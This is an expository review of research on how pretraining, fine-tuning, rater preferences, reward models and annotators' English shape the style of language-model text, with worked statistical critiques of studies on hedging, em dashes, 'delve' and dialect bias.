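Counting features in finished texts doesn't show where in a text the two models part ways. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, developed a method that does. The tuned model first answers a question q by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. This gives an answer o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on. For each position t, the researchers then give the base model the question and the answer so far:

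xₜ = q + o₁ + … + oₜ₋₁

The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers sort the tokens by this probability and find the rank η of oₜ, the token that the tuned model chose. If η is 1, the two models agree on the most probable token. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the results were:

| Type of position | Rank under the base model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
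| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

The researchers also compared three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted. Tokens that often shifted included "However", "cannot", "Here", "Thank" and "sorry". Words carrying factual content, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, mostly did not shift. The models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the base model ranked the tuned model's choice better than 5 on average.

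Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. Tuning can have a large effect on style even though it shifts only a small share of tokens, because a few shifted tokens can set the style for all the unshifted ones that follow. At every position, the base model predicts the next token of an answer that the tuned model began. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can easily continue in the same polite tone, although it might never have opened that way.

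A rank can also stay the same while the probability changes greatly. Suppose a base model gives "do not" a probability of 50% and "don't" 45%, and tuning changes these to 98% and 1%. "Do not" ranks first in both models, so the position counts as unshifted, yet "don't" has become 45 times less likely. A researcher interested in formality would need to compare the probabilities.

Swearing is harder still, because the method ranks only the tokens that the tuned model wrote. If that model never swears, the analysis includes no swear words. It would help to run the method in reverse, with the base model writing the text and the tuned model ranking each token. Words that tuning had suppressed would then rank poorly.

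### Recovering an assistant's style with a prompt

If the base model has already learned how an assistant writes, a suitable prompt should make it write that way. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts a general instruction and three example answers before each question. They wrote the examples to affirm the user's question, give some background, list points in detail and end with a summary that includes safety disclaimers.

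Lin and colleagues scored the answers to 1,000 instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or exceeded the tuned versions. They also cite *LIMA*, a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a capable assistant. Both results suggest that tuning selects a way of writing that the model already learned in pretraining.

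A model therefore gets the ability to write like an assistant from pretraining, but tuning makes that style the default, because a base model doesn't write that way without a special prompt. Under the first section's counterfactual definition, an assistant's formality when nobody asks for it is still attributable to tuning.

URIAL's example answers demonstrate the style in full, so the base model may simply be copying them rather than drawing on assistant-like writing in its corpus. A useful control would be to prompt it with three answers in an invented style that is absent from the web. If the base model picked up that style equally well, its success with URIAL would be weak evidence of how much assistant-like writing the corpus contained. The scores also measure the quality of the answers rather than how often they contained any stylistic feature. Counting Biber's features in the URIAL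 answers would show whether the prompt had also reproduced the participial clauses and nominalisations of a tuned model.

### Four pairs with no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Reinhart and colleagues. The study covers 17 models and argues that tuning doesn't cause the recognisable style of AI text. Only four base–tuned pairs bear on this claim, however. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts, and a program counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". For each feature, Mahapatra calculated an amplification ratio:

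AR = rate in the model's text / rate in a sample of its training corpus

For models whose corpus isn't public, a sample of the Pile stood in. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the corpus does. The average ratios for the four pairs were:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
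| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A high value can occur because there is no effect or because the measurement is too noisy to detect one. Mahapatra treats the base and tuned models as equivalent because every p-value is above 0.25, but the average ratio rose after tuning in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold.

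The noise comes largely from the averaging. Tuned OLMo used headers 2,097 times as often as its baseline, and this one feature supplies more than four fifths of its average of 104.60. Suppose the p-values come from a paired t-test across the 24 features, which would fit the reported numbers. The test statistic is:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √24)

If one feature changes by D and the other 23 stay the same, the average difference is D/24 and the standard deviation is D/√24. The standard error is then also D/24, so t equals 1 and p is about 0.33 however large D is, even if a model goes from no headers to one in every sentence. OLMo's p-value of 0.26 is close to what the test gives when one feature dominates. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for OLMo's average change runs from about −76 to +269, which includes both no change and a very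 large one.

Treating each pair as one observation wouldn't help either. If tuning had no effect, all four averages would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so even four consistent results wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level. To show that base and tuned models are equivalent, a researcher would have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

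The choice of baseline magnifies the largest ratio. Headers make up 0.000042% of Mahapatra's sample of Dolma, the baseline for OLMo, but 0.034% of the sample of the Pile, perhaps because the two corpora converted web pages to plain text differently. Measured against the Pile, tuned OLMo's rate of headers would be about 2.6 times the baseline instead of 2,097 times. A comparison of two stages of training doesn't need this baseline at all. Both models in a pair have the same one, so it cancels:

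log(AR_tuned / AR_base) = log(r_tuned / r_base)

Averaging these logarithms would also stop one rare feature from overwhelming the other 23. Another flaw is that the Mistral pair compares a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 tuned model.

Mahapatra's explanation for the style is still partly right. Essay prompts call for expository prose, while the corpora contain every kind of document, so any writer answering the prompts would depart from the corpus average, as base models do. Some of what people recognise as AI style in such essays may therefore be typical of expository prose. Reinhart and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each model with human text of the same kind, and they still find that tuning makes models write less like people.

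### Four em dashes

Small counts can mislead even when the design is sound. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured em dashes in essays by twelve tuned models. Without any instruction about formatting, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and GPT-5.4 used 1.43, while two tuned Llama models used none. To see what tuning had changed, Freeburg ran the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten essay topics. The base model produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned model produced none in 9,241.

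Freeburg takes this as confirmation that a slight tendency to use em dashes exists before tuning, and that Meta's tuning removed it. The strength of the evidence is easy to check. Suppose both models use em dashes at the same rate, and each dash is independent of the others. The base model wrote 47% of the words, so the chance that all four dashes would fall in its text is:

(8,186 / 17,427)⁴ ≈ 0.049

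This probability is just under 5%, but it covers only one direction. The opposite result, four dashes in the tuned text and none in the base text, would have seemed just as interesting and has a probability of 7.9%. The chance that all four dashes fall in the same text, whichever it is, is therefore almost 13%.

The dashes are also unlikely to be independent, because a writer who uses one in an essay often uses another. If all four came from a single essay, they count as one event, and the chance that it would occur in the base model's text is 47%. If they came from two essays, they count as two events, and the chance that both would occur in the base model's text is 22%. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how many of the ten essays contained a dash.

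Freeburg's main experiment adds roughly 10,000 words of unconstrained essays by the same tuned model, which also contain no dashes. Including them lowers the 4.9% to 0.8% if the dashes are independent, but the 47% only to 30% if the dashes all came from one essay. The added essays also came from a hosted copy of the model, while the base model ran locally in a compressed form. The comparison needs more text from the base model. With 100,000 words from each version, the base model's observed rate would give about 49 dashes, and a fall by half would be nearly three times the expected chance variation.

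The data do suggest, more modestly, that this base model doesn't overuse em dashes. The eight published essays in Freeburg's human baseline averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. At the average rate, the base model would have used about 26 dashes instead of 4. Any model trained on human writing will use some em dashes, so a rate this low doesn't need a special explanation, such as Freeburg's theory that models pick up a tendency to use dashes from text formatted in Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists).

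The finding also doesn't settle the old-books hypothesis discussed earlier, because the dashes people complain about come mostly from other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't released the base versions of those models, so outsiders can't test whether the models overused dashes before tuning.

### Prompts and sampling

Freeburg and Mahapatra both gave their base models essay tasks, but a base model isn't trained to follow instructions and may not write an essay. Lin and colleagues observed that base models may repeat a question, invent further questions or add context about it. Given Mahapatra's prompt "Analyze the key factors contributing to climate change", a base model might write the rest of a homework sheet, and a program would then count its numbered questions as numbered lists in an essay. Giving base models a text to continue largely avoids this problem.

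Giving the base model a special template or example answers makes it respond properly, but then the two models have different prompts, and the examples influence the base model's style. One solution is to test both models on the opening of a human text and, separately, on a question in chat format. If a feature distinguishes the models in both tests, tuning has probably changed the model's writing generally. If it appears only when the tuned model answers a chat question, tuning has taught the model to write that way in chat. Few studies run both tests. Toney and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 papers on how human machine-generated text seems and found that most didn't examine the effect of changing the prompt (see *llm style*).

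The way a program picks words from a model's probabilities also matters. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Below 1, it makes probable words more probable and rare words rarer. Suppose that at some point in a sentence a model must choose between a swear word and a mild alternative:

| | Base model swears | Tuned model swears | Ratio |
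|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.14% | 0.005% | 27 |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Mahapatra used a temperature of 0.7. At that setting, a tenfold effect of tuning would look like a 27-fold one, and the base model would swear about a seventh as often as it would at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding would hide the difference, because neither model would choose the swear word. Researchers should sample at a temperature of 1, or read the probabilities directly, to find out what a model learned, and use the product's settings to find out what users see.

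### Base models trained on assistants' text

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted a great deal of model-written text online, and later crawls have collected some of it. Developers may also add such text deliberately, as with the refusals in Maini and colleagues' pretraining experiment. A recent base model can therefore have an assistant's habits before its own post-training begins.

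Many people associate the phrase "delve into" with ChatGPT. Of the 13 models in Mahapatra's main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from 2024, used it most, at 178 times the rate in the Pile. The tuned version used it less than half as often. Because the phrase was there before tuning, it would usually be traced to human authors or corpus filters, but it may instead have come from ChatGPT essays in the training corpus.

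The size of the ratio is unreliable, because the Pile sample of about 30 million tokens contained only around 18 instances of the phrase. Measured against Dolma, where the phrase was seven times as common, Llama's ratio would be about 25. The essay prompts may also explain part of the ratio, since the phrase is more common in essays than in computer code.

A small model that Mahapatra trained from scratch provides a rough check on whether the essay prompts alone produce "delve into". Its corpus was part of the Pile, which dates from 2020 and so contains no text by ChatGPT. Given the same 15 prompts, the model never used the phrase in 1,000 outputs. At Llama's rate, and with an average length of 300 tokens, there would have been about 30 instances. This fits the idea that Llama learned the phrase from newer text, but the small model had only 410 million parameters and may have been too weak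 to write a recognisable essay.

A better test would use larger base models with documented corpora from before late 2022. Developers are unlikely to release a current assistant built on such a model, so researchers would have to do the post-training themselves, with examples written by people. If they used answers from an existing assistant, as many public fine-tuning collections do, tuning would reintroduce the habits they had kept out of the corpus.

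## Rater preferences, reward models and annotators' own English

When a feature appears only after post-training, people could have caused it in two ways. If the raters who guide preference optimisation choose answers containing "perhaps" less often, the model learns to write "perhaps" less often, regardless of how the raters write. If paid annotators write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, the model may copy their variety of English.

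Rater preferences and imitation of annotators' own English should leave different evidence. If raters prefer a style, that preference should show up in their choices and in the scores of reward models trained on those choices. If the tuned model has copied the annotators' variety of English, its text should resemble the English of their community, even in features that no rater would notice. Both can happen at once, because people may prefer answers that sound like the English they learned at school.

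### Hedging before and after RLHF

The most detailed evidence on rater preferences concerns hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, using 49 prompts. A program searched the answers for 105 weakeners, which lower the stated certainty of a claim ("perhaps", "I'm not sure"), and 76 strengtheners, which raise it ("I'm certain"). On average, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Strengtheners were a poor guide to accuracy, since only 53% of answers with one were correct.

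To find where this confidence came from, the researchers gave the same prompts to models from earlier stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the model with supervised fine-tuning used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. The Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between base and tuned versions. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned Llama 2 models had been through both.

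These figures don't measure how often a model hedges by default. Forty of the 49 prompts asked the model to express its certainty, so the results mainly show which kind of expression it chose when asked for one. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers included one. The models also date from 2023, and developers may have since changed how they train models to express doubt. The tuned models that Trhlik and colleagues tested in 2026 still hedged, so preference training has evidently not eliminated hedging.

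### How reward models score a hedged answer

Zhou and colleagues then tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it a question about a country's capital and the start of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the city. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

Reward models usually learn scores that predict raters' choices through this formula, where r is the score of each answer:

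P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If OpenAssistant's scores work this way, the gap of 5.89 between plain statements and weakeners would mean that a rater chooses the plain statement 99.7% of the time. The raters in the training data were nowhere near as consistent. Zhou and colleagues examined the four preference datasets behind the reward model and found these rates:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts | Share of such texts that were chosen |
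|---|---|---|---|
| With a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

The last column follows from the other two, because each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text. By this measure, raters disliked weakeners only slightly more than strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer difference in a pairwise analysis, where raters preferred texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

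The reward model may have penalised weakeners so heavily because the test used unnatural, unfinished answers. An answer that stops after "I think it's" is defective regardless of how much certainty it expresses, and a reward model trained on finished answers may score fragments erratically.

The preference data have a different weakness, since raters may have rejected hedged answers because those answers were worse. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, only 32% of answers with weakeners were correct. If hedged answers in the preference data were also less accurate, raters who cared only about accuracy would reject them more often without disliking hedges.

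Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided both problems by keeping the answer the same and changing only the hedge. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on questions from four benchmarks. They argued that a competent reward model should rank the four possibilities like this:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

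All five reward models tested, including OpenAssistant's and some of the highest-ranked recent ones, departed from this order by scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Length is unlikely to explain the result. The hedge makes an answer seven words longer, and OpenAssistant's model gave hedged answers lower scores even though it scored longer answers higher in a separate test.

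Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then removed the part of each activation h that lay along this direction:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

In a made-up two-dimensional example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h_new is (0, 4). The corrected reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they had originally ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. So the original models seem to have held some information about how reliable their rankings were, but a general penalty on hedging masked it.

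A developer could use this correction to test attribution directly by training two assistants from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. The difference in how often the two assistants hedge would be the effect of the penalty.

It would still be unclear how much of the penalty came from raters. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it may acquire some preferences from its corpus. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models score answers partly by their resemblance to the writing of particular language models. If a preference dataset includes many model-written answers, a reward model could learn to favour a model's style even though raters never consciously chose it.

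### Hedges and safety disclaimers

Zhou and colleagues found that RLHF shifted the balance away from weakeners. If hedging means using weakeners, their results contradict the general claim, sometimes made, that RLHF makes models hedge more. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a hedge.

An epistemic hedge lowers the certainty of a claim, as in "the rash is probably an allergy". A safety disclaimer warns about relying on the answer, as in "I'm not a doctor, so please see one". An assistant can state a diagnosis with complete confidence and still add the disclaimer.

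Preference data can reward disclaimers while penalising weakeners. RewardBench, a collection of paired answers for testing reward models, includes a request for help interpreting a blood test. According to *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models score African American Language, the preferred answer warns that the assistant wasn't designed to give reliable health information and recommends a professional. The rejected answer agrees to look at the results.

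Suppose 100 answers contain 20 weakeners and 5 disclaimers before RLHF, and 10 weakeners and 30 disclaimers afterwards. Counting both as hedges would show a rise from 25 to 40, although weakeners had halved. Researchers would need to classify whole sentences, because a word list can't fully separate the two. For example, "may" lowers certainty in "this may be an allergy" but warns of a known side effect in "this drug may cause drowsiness".

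Zhou and colleagues' experiments with users suggest one reason raters might reject weakeners. They showed 25 Americans the openings of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements and strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up about 90% of the answers with weakeners. A rater asked to pick the more helpful answer might reasonably mark down one that a user would have to check. This reason doesn't apply to a disclaimer about medical advice, which a rater following safety instructions might reward.

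### Do raters prefer the words that models overuse?

Raters might also reward particular words without noticing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become more common in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT overused, including "delve" and "intricate". They had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with these words and one without, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred. The 607 ratings they kept showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time, perhaps because they recognised the word as a sign of AI. The prompts also required ChatGPT to use the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

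In a larger test the next year, the same researchers first looked for words that became more common with tuning (Juzek and Ward, 2025, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*). They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to continue. Each model wrote more than two million words. A program labelled every word's part of speech, and a significance test selected the words that the tuned model used more.

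"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned model, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. In the base model's 2.3 million words, 0.6 per million is only one or two uses, so the exact size of the rise in "nuanced" is uncertain, though the rise itself is clear. "Radar" also made the list, because the tuned model more often kept to the topic of the few abstracts about radar. The tuned model used 813 of the 814 selected words significantly more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

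The method can't separate preference optimisation from supervised fine-tuning, since the tuned model had been through both. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer texts that contain these words. They gave each word a score:

score(w) = (percentage increase in w from base to tuned model) / 1,000

A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, with "underscore" scoring 2.8 and "nuanced" 8.3. Tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. The researchers discarded versions that were too long or too short, or that contained any of the 21 notorious words from their earlier study. They chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length and had the largest gaps in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

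The researchers recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, to resemble the people who often do annotation work. Each participant rated 20 pairs. They excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all the ratings as independent. Ratings by the same person, or of the same pair, are probably similar. They also fitted a model that allows for this, and reported a z-value of 33.2 for its estimate of 52.4%. That z-value compares the estimate with 0%, but chance is 50%. If they coded the choices as 0 and 1, the standard error is 0.524 / 33.2, or about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is then only 1.5 standard errors above chance,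 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49.3% to 55.5%. The experiment is consistent with a slight preference for these words or with none.

Even a slight preference could have a large effect, because training can amplify it. Preference optimisation usually raises the expected reward while penalising departures from the starting model, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. In theory, if raters choose text A over text B with probability p, the best solution changes the odds of writing A rather than B as follows:

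odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With p = 0.524 and β = 0.1 (a common choice for DPO), the factor is 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6. A model that was equally likely to write either version before training would afterwards write the high-scoring one 72% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, but a preference too weak for raters to notice can still change a model's style.

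Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. By the same formula, their preferences would make versions with the word about four times less likely relative to the alternatives, yet tuned Llama uses "nuanced" far more than base Llama does. Meta's raters may have judged the word before it became associated with AI, or it may have entered through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward offer an explanation like the first, but only tentatively, because they hadn't planned to analyse single words.

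The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the raters' region matters, because it had no comparison group from the United States or Britain. Juzek and Ward suggest other reasons for a preference, including the raters' age and the pressure to judge unfamiliar text quickly, which might lead people to treat impressive words as a sign of quality.

### Reward models and African American Language

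*Rejected Dialects* tested whether reward models favour one dialect of English over another. The researchers used two sets of rules to translate RewardBench's pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which are mostly in White Mainstream English, into African American Language. One set changed grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and the other changed spelling to reflect pronunciation. Seventeen reward models then scored the original and translated answers.

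All 17 reward models were less accurate at identifying the preferred answer after translation. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 models. The models also gave translated answers lower scores, with paired effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03. If the differences were normally distributed, the mainstream version would score higher in about 67% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model.

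The bias persisted when the question was also in African American Language, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85 in favour of a mainstream reply. A model optimised for these scores would learn to answer in mainstream English by default rather than match the user's dialect.

The results were quite different for text written by people. The researchers collected 2,365 passages of African American Language, mostly tweets, along with mainstream versions written by people. Nine reward models scored the African American Language versions significantly higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no significant difference.

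Translation may explain part of this contrast. The RewardBench pairs were mainstream English originals machine-translated into African American Language, while most of the human-written pairs were African American Language originals translated into mainstream English. If reward models penalise the slight awkwardness of translated text, they would favour mainstream English in the first collection and African American Language in the second. The second collection also had no questions, so the reward models scored isolated posts, which is far from their usual task. A fairer test would have speakers of both dialects write original answers to the same questions.

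Confirming the bias wouldn't show that raters caused it. *Rejected Dialects* found little African American Language in preference datasets, so a reward model may be less reliable on the dialect because it was rare in the training data. Some speakers may also prefer replies in mainstream English. The study cites research by Finch and colleagues (2025), in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role. Corpus filters also already remove much of the dialect, so a model might seldom use it by default even if the reward model were unbiased.

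### "Delve" and African annotators

The other possibility is that models copy the English of the people who train them. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern proposed in the *Guardian* that this explains why ChatGPT uses "delve" so often. Juzek and Ward, summarising the hypothesis in a 2024 study, write that the word may be more common in the varieties of English that annotators speak, such as Nigerian English.

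A model could pick up "delve" by copying annotators only if they wrote answers containing the word. Raters who only compare answers can't introduce a word that the model never produces, though they can make an existing one more common. Evidence that Nigerians use "delve" more often would fit either explanation, since people may also prefer familiar words.

Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety of English. But most of these collections have only about a million words, which is small for counting words that may occur a few times per million.

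Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, did find that "delve" itself was about four times as frequent in written Nigerian English as in American English. Chooi counted bigrams (pairs of consecutive words) containing "delve" and found five in about 400,000 words of Nigerian text and 22 in 7 million words of American text. Each use of "delve" normally belongs to two bigrams, one with the word before it and one with the word after, so the Nigerian figure may come from only about three uses.

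### A natural experiment with Llama

Chooi also tested whether annotators' English affects a model's style more generally. The annotation company Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, after Meta released Llama 2 (July 2023) but before it released Llama 3.1 (July 2024). If Meta used Scale AI's annotators, as Chooi considers highly likely, Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi left out Llama 3 because Meta released it only weeks after the closure.

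The study compared a base and a tuned model from each family. All four answered questions from two standard benchmarks, and Chooi measured how far their use of bigrams was from a Nigerian and an American corpus. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the proportions of each bigram in two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance is:

√(½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M))

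The distance is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the texts share no bigrams. Suppose one text always uses "it is" and another uses "it is" and "it's" equally often, and there are no other bigrams. Then P is (1, 0), Q is (0.5, 0.5), M is (0.75, 0.25) and the distance is about 0.56.

A tuned model may differ from its base model for many reasons unrelated to Nigerian annotators. Chooi therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each family changed. Here is an invented example:

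| Model | Distance to American English | Distance to Nigerian English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier base | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Earlier tuned | 0.58 | 0.55 | +0.03 |
| Later base | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Later tuned | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.03 |

A higher number in the last column means that the text is relatively closer to Nigerian English. Tuning raises it by 0.05 in the earlier family and lowers it by 0.01 in the later one, so the difference in differences is 0.06. Any tuning effect that was the same in both families would cancel out. In this example, the earlier tuned model is farther from Nigerian English than its base model was, and it counts as moving toward Nigerian English only because it moved even farther from American English.

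The same is true of Chooi's results:

| Model | Distance to American English | Distance to Nigerian English | American minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, tuned | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

Tuning raised the last column by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Chooi describes this as a move toward Nigerian English in Llama 2 and away from it in Llama 3.1, although both tuned models were farther from both corpora than their base models. The difference in differences is 0.0049, and Chooi gives no confidence interval, so it's unclear whether a different set of questions would have reversed it.

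The two base models have the same gap, which makes a difference in pretraining a less likely explanation. Chooi notes that the models' pretraining text is mostly American English, yet both are closer to the Nigerian corpus than to the American one, so the measure must reflect something besides dialect. The corpora differ greatly in size, and Chooi acknowledges that they may also contain different kinds of writing.

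### Contractions and formal English

To see which expressions contributed to the result, Chooi scored each bigram by multiplying two numbers. The first was how much more common the bigram was in the Nigerian corpus than in the American one. The second was its increase from base to tuned Llama 2, minus its increase from base to tuned Llama 3.1.

The top ten bigrams that linked Llama 2 with the Nigerian corpus included "it is", "is not" and "such as". Those that linked Llama 3.1 with the American corpus included "it's a", "it's not", "i was" and "and then". Chooi connects the missing contractions with research describing formal English as a mark of education in Nigeria, where many people learn the language mainly at school.

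The lists could equally reflect register. "I was" and "and then" are typical of stories, while "such as" and "should be" suit explanation. If the American corpus contained more narrative, a model with an explanatory style would seem more Nigerian without any influence from Nigerians. Contractions are also a weak marker of the annotators' habits. Chooi cites a survey in which 87% of students at one Nigerian college used contractions in writing, although many thought doing so harmed their English.

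Chooi argues that if post-training generally made models more formal, both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 would have come to use fewer contractions, but Llama 3.1 came to use more. The bigram scores can't establish that increase. If "it's not" fell from 10 to 2 uses per 10,000 words in Llama 2 and from 10 to 8 in Llama 3.1, the changes would be −8 and −2, making the second number in the score −6. If the phrase were also less common in the Nigerian corpus, the first number would be negative too, and the product would be positive. "It's not" would then appear on the list that links Llama 3.1 with American English, although both models had reduced it. Reporting the rate of contractions in each of the four models would show whether Llama 3.1 came to use more of them.

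The result for "delve" depends on how one measures the increase. Tuning multiplied the rate by about eight in Llama 2 and six in Llama 3.1, which slightly favours the hypothesis. But the rate rose more in absolute terms in Llama 3.1, and the tuned Llama 3.1 also used the word more often than the tuned Llama 2, with 12 bigrams against 7 in texts of similar length. Chooi concludes that the counts are too small to support a strong claim.

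### What else changed between the releases

A difference-in-differences design assumes that, without the change being studied, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Here that means tuning would have shifted Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 equally between American and Nigerian English if their annotators had come from the same places. The matching base models don't test this assumption, because it concerns what happened after pretraining.

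Chooi acknowledges that Meta may have chosen different supervised fine-tuning examples for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Juzek and Ward report that Llama 2 used RLHF for preference optimisation and Llama 3 used DPO. The tuned Llama 2 model had 13 billion parameters and the Llama 3.1 model had 8 billion. Any of these differences could affect contractions, and so could a decision by Meta to make its newer assistant friendlier.

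The closure of Remotasks is also an imprecise indicator of who did the work. Workers in Kenya and Pakistan lost access at the same time, so the design can't isolate the effect of Nigerian workers. Meta released Llama 3.1 four and a half months after the closure and could have used annotations collected before it. It also isn't public how many Nigerians worked on Llama 2, if any did, or whether they wrote answers or only compared them.

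To check whether annotators' English shaped Llama 2, Chooi suggests repeating the analysis with Kenyan and Philippine English, because Remotasks closed in Kenya but not in the Philippines. If it did, the tuned version of Llama 2 should show a relative shift toward Kenyan English that disappears in Llama 3.1, with no such change for Philippine English. A similar change for Philippine English would point to a general shift in formality.

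An experiment could separate the effects of writing and rating by varying the writers and raters independently. Researchers would recruit annotators in Nigeria and the United States and give both groups the same instructions. They would train one model on each group's written answers, then put each model through preference optimisation twice, once with each group's choices, to produce four final models. If the rate of contractions changed with the writers but not with the raters, the models would have copied the annotators' own English. The reverse result would mean that they had learned the annotators' preferences.

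## Tracing a style to training documents

An experiment with annotators could show whose habits a model picked up, but not which documents it learned them from. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given output or behaviour. Some look for training text that resembles the output, while others estimate how the model would differ if it had not been trained on a particular example.

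Resemblance between a training document and a model's output does not show that the document caused the output's style. If a model writes "I hope this helps" and a million training documents contain the phrase, deleting any one of them would leave the habit unchanged. A document can also contribute to a habit without sharing a distinctive phrase with the output. For example, a thousand formal letters might each make formal answers slightly more likely.

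### Exact matches with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a public tool that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models for passages that also appear in an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every span of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A span can't run past the end of a sentence or form part of a longer match.
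2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23 spans.
3. For each span it retrieves up to 10 documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It sorts the documents by BM25, a search-engine score that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query here is the user's prompt plus the answer.

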